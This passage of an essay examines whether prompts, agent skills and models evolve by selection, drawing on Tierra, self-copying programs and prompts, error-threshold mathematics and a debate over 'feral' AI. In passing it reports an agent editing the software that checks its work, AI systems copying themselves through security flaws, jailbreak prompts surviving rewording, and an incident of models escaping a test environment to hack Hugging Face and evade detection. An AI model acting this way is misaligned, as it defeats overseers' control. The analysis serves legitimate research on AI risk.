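The variation was also uneven across collections. One collection accounted for 694 of the 1,126 sets of edits, while another had only two despite being forked 2,764 times. The most common type of edit changed the information at the top of a SKILL.md file, usually the description that determines when an agent loads the skill. People often made these edits to get their agent to use the skill at all.

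Many people fork a project only to propose a change to the original. Xiong and Zhang retrieved 54,118 such proposals for OpenClaw, and its main repository received 16,832 commits in May 2026 alone. The framework changes quickly, but largely as a single line of descent, because much of its variation flows back into one shared version and each release replaces the last.

Some developers do start separate lines. *ASTELD* lists NanoClaw, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and Nanobot, which all appeared within two weeks in early 2026, as forks of OpenClaw. But a project with a similar name and purpose may have been written from scratch, inheriting an idea but no code. Similar designs are also weak evidence of copying. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that many teams had independently designed a main agent that hands parts of a task to subordinate agents.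 The teams had different reasons for the details, such as saving money in Claude Code and isolating tasks from one another in OpenAI's Codex. One agent, Pi, omits subordinate agents from its core by design.

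## Programs and prompts that copy themselves

A skill spreads only when someone decides to copy it, but some computer programs contain instructions for copying themselves. Researchers have watched such programs evolve by natural selection since the early 1990s.

### How Tierra's programs copied themselves

The biologist Thomas Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra, with memory for about 60,000 instructions (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). He put in one program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor, which did nothing except copy itself.

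Patterns of four do-nothing instructions mark the ancestor's beginning and end. The program searches for both marks, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of free memory that size. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. It then runs an instruction that makes the copy a separate program with its own share of processor time. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813.

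After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs fill 80% of Tierra's memory. From then on, the system deletes programs to make room, mainly old ones and those that have made many errors. Each new program therefore replaces another, so competition is as strong as in Promptbreeder.

An ordinary computer would make perfect copies, so Ray added errors. Each instruction is five bits (ones and zeros), and Tierra flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, 92% to 97% of the ancestor's copies contain no copying error. Tierra also flips a random bit anywhere in memory about once every 10,000 steps, and occasionally gets the result of an instruction slightly wrong.

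Almost any random change breaks a program in most machine code, as it did in Hintze's language models that train their own offspring. Ray designed Tierra's language so that programs would be more likely to still work after such changes. It has only 32 instructions, and a program finds its own parts by searching for patterns instead of using exact addresses.

### How parasites arose

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. If an error changes 1100 to 1110, the search for the program's end stops at the copying routine. The program then measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine.

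The short offspring can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program searches for a copying routine, the search continues into nearby memory, where it may find the ancestor's. The short program can then use that routine to copy itself, as a parasite with little more than half as much code to copy as its host. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, it is a scaffolded reproducer, like a virus. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps.

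Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the 45-instruction parasite. A 51-instruction parasite later evolved that could exploit them. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. In one long run, a program evolved that copied three instructions instead of one on each pass through its copying loop, so it spent less time on checks and jumps.

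Ray did not design any of these strategies or score the programs. Once parasites were common, evolution could continue even without the added errors, because inexact copying by parasites moved pieces of code between programs.

### Why computer viruses rarely evolve

Ordinary computer viruses also contain code for copying themselves, and they spread across real computers. Ray wrote that they are capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution". Computers copy them exactly, so most have no heritable variation, and a copying error would almost certainly break the virus.

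A person can edit a computer virus and release the new version. Its copies inherit the change, and they may spread further if the change is an improvement. This is directed variation, as with prompts, but the virus can't produce it on its own. An agent that copied its own text files could also rewrite them.

Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety. A self-copying program that evolved on real machines might be hard to eradicate because its code would keep changing. Tierra's programs can run only on its simulated computer and are just data anywhere else.

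### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues showed that self-copying programs can also emerge from random code.

The experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. Their programming language has ten instructions, including two that copy a byte from one place to another, and most other byte values do nothing. As in Tierra, nobody scores the programs. The system repeatedly picks two at random, joins them end to end, runs them as one, and separates them again. The code can overwrite any of the 128 bytes, so both programs may change.

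A soup full of copies compresses into a much smaller file than a random one, so the researchers could detect when a self-copying program had taken over. This happened within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. It happened about as often without random mutations, but in only three of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another, and less because of random mutations or lucky starting programs.

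*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, casts doubt on that explanation. The 2024 experiments detected a self-copying program only after it had taken over, and many such programs disappear before then. Even when the researchers put a working one into a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. They therefore tested programs individually. They ran each program beside random data, then ran the resulting copy beside new random data, and continued for five rounds. Because some bytes have no function, a program passed if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably reappeared.

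In the interacting soup, the first self-copying program appeared after an average of 5 million tests. Purely random programs took 29 million tests, but only 450,000 when the researchers made half the bytes instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find self-copying programs, but they need it to spread, because a program can copy itself over another only when the two run side by side.

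The programming language also matters. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a self-copying program emerge, although one they wrote by hand often took over. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

### Texts that language models keep repeating

A similar experiment can be done with text, with a language model in place of the computer that runs the code. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) fed models' answers back to them as prompts and looked for texts that kept reappearing. They used three small open-weight models: Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, TinyDolphin with 1.1 billion and Mistral with 7 billion.

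In the simpler set-up, which they called a monologue, one model answers a prompt, then answers its own answer, and so on. They counted a text as self-replicating if it appeared word for word at least four times at regular intervals. Across 15 runs per model, Qwen produced such a text after a median of 13 steps and TinyDolphin after 21. Mistral took an average of 191.

Stenzel and colleagues compared wording using edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They compared meaning using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

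The texts that persisted were mostly bland. Given a random string of letters and digits, TinyDolphin and Qwen soon settled into offers of help. One run with Mistral began with the question of whether AI would take over the world. After 120 steps, it was producing paragraph after paragraph praising ethical collaboration. The meaning stayed stable, though the wording never quite repeated, with small changes such as "vital" for "essential".

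The second set-up was a soup of a few prompts. At each step, a randomly chosen model received one prompt, with at least one other as context, and its answer replaced that prompt. With five prompts and the two smaller models, the texts became nearly identical, with an edit distance of about 2. They differed only in formatting, because TinyDolphin put a space before each text, while Qwen removed the trailing space and added a line break.

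With all three models, a mixture of languages soon became English only, because TinyDolphin answered everything in English. One soup began with three prompts from the Declaration of Human Rights and ended with the models generating text about faulty code for a web page.

These results don't show that the texts are replicators. A model that gives much the same answer to almost any prompt will produce a series of similar texts even if none passes anything on to the next. The same problem arose with the spiral personas.

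To test whether a phrase is inherited or comes from the model, a researcher could change "happy to help" to "glad to help" in one text. If later answers keep "glad", they have inherited the change. If they go back to "happy", the phrase is coming from the model.

The soup that ended with web-page code is better evidence of inheritance than the offers of help. TinyDolphin and Mistral produced the same sentence about an error in the code's font size, and neither model would be likely to write that sentence without having seen it.

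Selection also requires texts to multiply, but in a monologue each text only replaces the last. In the soup, the model's answer replaces the prompt, so a text used as context can gain a second copy if the answer resembles it more than the prompt. However, chance has a large effect in a population of three or five texts. Partly for this reason, Stenzel and colleagues left a full comparison with earlier evolutionary experiments for future work.

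Researchers have also shown in security tests that some prompts can spread themselves between AI systems.

### Eigen's error threshold

A file copy of a prompt is normally exact, but a model that writes the prompt out again, or a person who retypes it from memory, may change some words. In 1971, while studying the origin of life, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how many copying errors a sequence can tolerate before selection can no longer preserve it.

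Suppose that each of *L* symbols has a probability *q* of being correct in the copy. The whole copy is then exact with probability *q*<sup>*L*</sup>. If the original leaves *σ* copies for every one that a mutant leaves, only *σq*<sup>*L*</sup> of them are exact. The original persists only if this number is greater than 1, so its copying advantage has to satisfy

*σ* > 1/*q*<sup>*L*</sup>.

This simple version assumes that all mutants do equally badly and that no mutant changes back into the original.

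If each word of a 200-word prompt survives copying 99% of the time, about 13% of copies are exact (0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.134). The exact text persists only if it leaves more than about 7.5 times as many copies as its mutants do. Doubling the prompt's length squares this figure, so a 400-word prompt must leave more than about 56 times as many.

A text that passes the threshold may still be rare. In the same model, its share of the population settles at (*σq*<sup>*L*</sup> − 1)/(*σ* − 1). If each copy of the 200-word prompt leaves ten times as many copies as each mutant does, the exact text makes up less than 4% of the population.

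Tierra's copying is much more accurate. Counting only copying errors, the 80-instruction ancestor needs an advantage of between 3% and 8% over its mutants.

The threshold is a serious problem for theories of early life, because early life had no enzymes to correct copying errors. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) points out that even an optimistic error rate of 1% would limit a molecule to about 100 units.

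### When a reworded prompt still works

The figure of 7.5 is for preserving the exact text, but people usually care about a prompt's effect. A copy that changes "use short sentences" to "keep sentences short" should work about as well. Biologists make a similar distinction between an RNA molecule's sequence and its folded shape, which largely determines its function.

Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, worked out the threshold for preserving the shape. Let *λ* be the fraction of single changes that do no harm. Each symbol is then either correct or harmlessly changed with probability *q* + *λ*(1 − *q*), and a whole copy still works with probability

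(*q* + *λ*(1 − *q*))<sup>*L*</sup>.

The table applies this formula to the 200-word prompt, with each word still surviving 99% of the time. "Advantage" now means the advantage of all working versions over broken ones.

| Word changes that do no harm | Copies that still work | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 7.5 times |
| 50% | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 67% | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 82% | 1.2 times |

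Nobody seems to have measured *λ* for ordinary prompts. It may be high for some jailbreak prompts, since the variants Shen and colleagues tested still worked with about a tenth of their words changed.

Padding also doesn't add to the advantage a prompt needs. Eigen and his colleagues considered a stretch of a gene that has no effect on how well a molecule is copied, and *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* explains that such a stretch doesn't count towards the maximum length. If only 50 of the prompt's 200 words affect its success, it needs an advantage of about 1.7.

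Tolerance of copying errors is limited even when most single changes are harmless. An earlier formula implied that a moderate share of harmless changes could remove the error threshold. Takeuchi and colleagues showed that the formula did not account for the number of errors in each copy when copying is inaccurate. If 80% of single changes are harmless, a copy with five changes has only about a one-in-three chance of being unharmed (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33).

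Their formula also assumes that changes don't affect one another. A prompt might state the same warning twice, so that deleting one sentence is harmless but deleting both removes the warning. RNA has such interactions too. In the molecule that Takeuchi and colleagues examined, up to 35% of copies with five changes that were each harmless alone lost the right shape.

The formula's prediction was nevertheless close to the result of their simulations of RNA molecules 76 units long, in which molecules with the right shape copied themselves ten times as fast as the rest. It predicted that the shape would persist up to an error rate of 5% per unit, and the simulated limit was between 4.5% and 4.8%. If every change were harmful, the limit would be about 3%. The molecules also became more tolerant of changes as they evolved, and the share of changes that were harmless rose from about 31% to 40%.

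Estimates of how much tolerance of mutations raises the error threshold vary widely. Szilágyi and colleagues cite an RNA enzyme whose threshold rises from an error rate of 4.2% to 14.4% when only its shape has to survive, but *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox of the Origin of Life* found that harmless mutations moved the threshold by only a few per cent in its models.

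Whether there is a sharp error threshold also depends on the fitness landscape. In Eigen's simple version, one sequence is good and all mutants are equally bad. Schuster, in *The mathematics of Darwin's theory of evolution*, reports that smooth landscapes have no error threshold. If each changed word makes a prompt only slightly worse, the prompt's effect may weaken gradually as errors increase rather than suddenly disappear.

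All these models treat errors as random, but the changes a language model makes when it copies text are not. It may correct a spelling mistake from an earlier copy, which helps preserve the text. It may also replace an odd phrase with a more usual one, even if the prompt worked because of the odd phrase. A language model could therefore preserve conventional instructions well and still lose a prompt like Promptbreeder's one-word "SOLUTION".

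## What selection acts on, and who does the selecting

A prompt can keep its effect even when copying errors change its wording. Anyone who says that prompts evolve therefore has to specify whether the wording or the effect is evolving. The same applies to adapters, skills and whole models.

### Which thing is the replicator

In *Darwin's LLMs*, Ben Turtel applies Dawkins's distinction between replicators and vehicles to language models. Genes are replicators, and an organism is the vehicle that houses them and through which they affect the world. Turtel argues that a language model is also a vehicle, and that the replicators are the traits and patterns of weights that make people more likely to copy the model.

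Dawkins chose genes over organisms as the unit of selection because sexual reproduction breaks up an animal's combination of genes in every generation, while a short stretch of DNA can pass intact through many bodies. But people normally copy a model's weight file whole. If one pattern in the file makes the model good at programming and another makes it flatter its users, both are copied exactly as often as the file. Selection can't favour one over the other until someone fine-tunes or merges the model and changes only one of them.

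Turtel describes a way for a trait to spread beyond the model file that contains it. Anthropic researchers found that a model can acquire another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the other model generated. They call this subliminal learning. The preference spreads without the rest of the first model, as one would expect if the replicator were smaller than the model.

Prompts and skills contain no weights, so Turtel's definition needs widening to cover them. One workable rule is to look for the largest piece that usually survives many rounds of copying intact. For skills this is often the whole file, since about half of the SKILL.md files that Destefanis and colleagues collected were exact copies. For the Cursor rule with phone and web versions, it is more likely the two general lines that somebody kept while replacing the list of tools.

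### Success that depends on a host

None of these pieces succeeds alone. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents' results on 87 tasks with and without skills, and concludes that how much a skill helps depends on which agent and model use it.

Suppose skill A works 80% of the time on one host model and 40% on another, while skill B works 60% of the time on both. If people copy skills in proportion to their success, A spreads when more than half of users have the first model, and B spreads when fewer than half do. A shift in the two models' market shares could reverse the direction of selection even if neither skill changed.

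This doesn't make a skill and its host a single replicator, because people pass on the skill without the model. A gene's effect likewise depends on the other genes in the body, but biologists can average its success over all the bodies it occurs in. The same average works for a skill that people use with many models. But if a company always releases a system prompt with one model and replaces both together, only the pair competes.

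### Traits that spread with a useful package

Hitchhiking can carry a mediocre skill along in a popular catalogue, and it can also happen within a single file. For example, people might copy a skill for reading invoices 10% more often than its rivals because it handles scanned pages well. Its author may also have happened to include an instruction to write all dates in the American order, which nobody wants and few people notice. After 48 rounds, the skill would have grown from 1% of the copies in use to half, and the date instruction would have spread with it.

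A comparison of these files would show that the ones with American dates left more copies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) uses a condition from Godfrey-Smith that a trait must help cause the extra copies for selection to be acting on it. One could check this by comparing versions of the skill that differ only in the date instruction. If people copy both versions equally often, the date instruction is not what made the skill spread.

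An unwanted instruction can spread widely with a useful skill, because many users never edit their copies. Versions without the instruction exist only if some users do.

### Useful or merely copied

People usually copy an artifact because they expect it to be useful, but its evolutionary success depends only on how often it is copied. When users can't tell in advance how well artifacts work, the most copied ones may not be the most useful.

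In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested whether the most downloaded models are also the best. They evaluated more than 2,000 models from four families on Hugging Face. They called a model a hidden gem if it was outside the top 1% by downloads, inside the top 1% by performance, and better than every popular model in its family. All four families contained hidden gems. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the best popular model solved 83.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, and a rarely downloaded one solved 96.0%. In the Mistral 7B family, the figures were 40.6% and 80.7%.

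Choosing the best of hundreds of scores exaggerates the winner's lead, but a 40-point difference in mathematics is far too large to be luck. A fine-tuned model may also do well on a test because it trained on similar questions. On a combined score for several kinds of task, the lead was between 0.8 and 3.4 points in three families and 14 points in Mistral's. More than 90% of the hidden gems had no documentation of their strengths, so users had little chance of finding them.

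*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least popular 80%. The popular models tended to have fuller documentation, with longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and code. This is only a correlation. A good description may attract users, but the developers of good models may also write more.

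*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) found that ranking skills by their relevance to a task misses some that would help more. A skill can match the task's topic without explaining the difficult steps.

Rankings can also magnify a small lead. Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads or likes, two measures that Wu and colleagues found to be only moderately correlated (0.36). If 100 people a day choose between two equally good adapters, and 70 take whichever is listed first, a lead of one download on the first morning grows by 40 a day and passes 1,000 within a month. Downloads are counted per listing, so an exact copy of the file uploaded under another name starts from zero. A ranking can therefore make one file common without making later files any better.

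Copying and usefulness can also diverge when an artifact causes its own copying. A skill might include an instruction for agents to recommend it to other agents, and could spread because of that one line. They can also diverge when the person who chooses the artifact isn't the one who has to use it, as when a manager installs a tool for a whole department.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

According to Hendrycks, an AI can win adoption by being useful or by only appearing useful. His argument has two premises. The first is that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because companies and armed forces that hold back will lose to those that don't. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends to be selfish.

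For example, one company may tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it should do better on average, and other companies will copy it.

Whether this happens depends on how often people catch such agents. Suppose the looser rule gives an agent 5% more copies per round, but customers discover and drop a share *d* of the rule-breaking agents each round. The looser rule spreads only if 1.05(1 − *d*) > 1, so *d* must be below about 4.8%. Lewontin's conditions are met whether *d* is above or below that threshold, so we can't use them to predict whether selfishness will spread.

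### Breeding and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet many breeds became docile because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

They call a population domesticated if people decide which of its members reproduce, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

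Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's graded test to argue that AI evolution is a marginal case. Developers borrow freely from unrelated lines, make large planned changes, and choose what to keep with a purpose in mind. Boudry and Friederich consider the purposeful choice the most important of these differences.

However, the five of Godfrey-Smith's parameters that matter most for AI artifacts don't include purposeful choice. A population of prompts could have faithful copying, plenty of variation and strong competition even if people chose every parent. Hendrycks quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution can occur whether or not humans do the choosing. But they think human choice is decisive for which traits evolve, and the example of dogs supports this.

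Another reason Hendrycks sets the distinction aside is that competition limits what people can choose. If a company has to pick whichever AI keeps it in business, its preferences have little influence on the result. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines also compete fiercely but have become much safer, because passengers care about safety and an airline that neglects it can lose its reputation and business.

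In the calculation above, *d* is high for airlines because everyone hears about a crash. Users are much less likely to notice a harmful line in a skill, so the airline example is less reassuring for small artifacts.

### Husbandry or ecology

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections to his work with Friederich.

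One objection is that farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control. A sheep with more wool is no harder to keep in a field. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make their systems harder to control. Boudry replies that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and that these programs now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control.

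The chess example shows that ability in one domain doesn't automatically threaten control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent may be able to edit the software that checks its work, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

Another objection is that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Open weights and agent templates are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions survive. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

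Boudry answers that selection by many separate breeders is still selective breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from many separate decisions, often made without any intention to change the crop or breed. He adds that a variety of breeders should make it less likely that one selfish type takes over, because people will want different things, as they do with dogs.

Preferences that users share add up, even when their other preferences cancel out. Suppose ten groups of users each prefer a different style of prompt, but all ten copy prompts with exciting descriptions 5% more often. No style gains overall, because the groups' style preferences offset each other. But prompts with exciting descriptions grow from 1% to half of all prompts in about 94 rounds of copying, even if no group intended to make descriptions more exciting.

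Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a platform may select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and attackers may select for offensive capability. Boudry accepts this, but says that people are still breeding those systems for profit or attack, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He thinks calling such systems selfish explains no more than saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people who like fluffy dogs.

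This answer works when somebody wants the trait. It works less well if a platform keeps whichever persona holds users longest and ends up with one that makes them feel guilty for leaving. The platform chose to measure time spent, possibly without anyone there choosing to make users feel guilty.

### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered it in July 2026. Their *Reply to Boudry* argues that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, for example, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing the failure.

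Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders always worked this way until recently, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour with no knowledge of genetics. He grants that this carries risks, and his paper with Friederich gives the example of breeders who tried to improve potatoes and sometimes produced poisonous ones.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AI agents could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including copying themselves with heritable variation. Boudry answers that deception in biology depends on a feedback loop: a moth whose wing pattern fools birds leaves more offspring with that pattern. A language model already in use gains no extra copies by deceiving someone, so he thinks it only appears to deceive.

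A skill can have the feedback loop that Boudry asks for. If its description exaggerates what it does and more people copy it as a result, every copy contains the same exaggeration. As with the moth, this requires no intention to deceive. But nobody seems to have measured whether exaggeration makes people copy a skill more often.

The reply cites two experiments as evidence that the danger is close. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in the other, they copied themselves by exploiting security flaws in other computers. Müller and colleagues say this ability did not evolve but could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

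They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the benefits lost by giving up a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### What might happen if AI went feral

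Both sides expect feral AI to be hard to eradicate. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that any imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For example, an update that blocks the common jailbreak prompts favours rare variants that still work.

The researchers fear that evolving AI could eventually replace or dominate humans. Boudry instead expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI systems help hunt feral ones.

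One reader of his essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they keep many of the traits breeders gave them. Inherited traits may persist even more strongly in agents made of text files that run on a rented model. Selection could change the files, but the files could only bring out behaviour that the model was capable of and its training allowed.

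### A proposal for measurable thresholds

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but argue that regulators can't use it until they can measure it. They propose that developers assess five properties of the whole system around a model:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances without human help;
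- whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether anything produces new variants, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, engagement or the market favour some variants over others;
- whether it can act on its surroundings through web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for system prompts, memories, adapters, merged models and sets of tools. Their conditions for release would include a ban on agents that rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Each agent variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

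The records would help research as well as safety, because most public models and prompts come with no statement of what they were derived from. However, revoking a signature works only on computers that check for it.

The proposal calls for thresholds for the five properties but gives no numbers. By its criteria, a public collection of skills already has inheritance, variation and selection, and many of the skills can run commands on a user's computer. The collection mostly lacks copying without human help.

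One could measure that property by the average number of further copies each copy leads to without a person's decision. If each copy of a skill leads to 1.2 others and agents alone decide to make 5% of those, the figure is 0.06. The skill would then die out if people stopped choosing it, whereas a skill with a figure above 1 could keep spreading.

### Do many separate choices amount to natural selection?

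Both sides agree that prompts, adapters, agent scaffolds and code evolve by selection in Lewontin's sense. They disagree about what to expect when thousands of people, ranking systems and agents make separate choices and no one is trying to shape the population.

Boudry and Friederich recount that Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection. A farmer who keeps the best animals and eats the rest may change the breed over many years without meaning to. Much copying of prompts and skills is also unconscious selection, because people want something that works today and don't think about what prompts will be like next year.

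Boudry and Friederich's own paper makes it harder to claim that selection by many people always counts as breeding. They hold that cultural evolution is relatively blind when people copy songs, rituals or beliefs without much reflection, and that it can then work against people's interests, as with superstitions and addictions. These also spread through the actions of many separate people. Whether selection counts as breeding therefore also depends on whether those people notice a trait and want it.

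Traits of the same file can spread for different reasons. In the invoice skill, people are breeding for the ability to read scanned pages, while the American dates spread by accident. If the skill also has an exaggerated description that attracts more users, selection favours the exaggeration although no user wants it. Someone who installs a catalogue of 200 skills has chosen the catalogue, but has not deliberately selected every line in it.

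Ranking systems and agents can also influence which traits spread without anyone planning it. The person who decides that a website will sort by downloads may have no view on which traits this will favour. Boudry and Friederich argue that highly intelligent AI systems might plan their own evolution, which would then not be blind. But an agent that picks a skill to finish a spreadsheet is no more trying to shape how skills evolve than a hurried user would be.

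### Evidence that could settle it

The hidden gems show that useful models can remain rare, which suggests that selection for usefulness is weak. They don't show that selection favours anything harmful, since that would require an example of an artifact that spreads because of a trait that leaves its users worse off.

A registry could test this by randomly showing users either an accurate or an exaggerated description of the same skill. The exaggeration would be spreading against users' interests if more people copied the skill with the exaggerated description, got worse results than they would have with another skill, and passed the exaggeration on. The registry could then publish the skill's success rate. If the exaggerated version lost its advantage, users had been acting like breeders with poor information. If it kept spreading among people who knew the success rate and said they would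 rather not use it, comparing its spread to a breeder's choice would explain very little.

A change in what people want would provide another test. Breeders can stop breeding for a trait when they lose interest in it. If users stopped wanting a feature of a prompt and it still spread to new files, something other than their preferences would be responsible. Remaining in old files wouldn't count, since old instructions often stay in a file simply because nobody dares to delete them.

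The most useful evidence on copying by agents would be logs that record whether a person or an agent chose each skill. Researchers could then compare the versions that agents and people favour. If agents choose by relevance, the descriptions might match common requests more closely over time while the instructions got no better. A line of skills that agents wrote, chose and passed on for many rounds, without human approval at any step, would be much closer to an ecosystem than anything people do on GitHub.

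Escape from control would not by itself show that AI systems are evolving. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* pointed to an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, hacked Hugging Face and set up a swarm of short-lived workspaces to avoid detection. The reader took this as functional self-preservation and replication. To show evolution, investigators would also have to find heritable differences among the copies that made some spread more than others.
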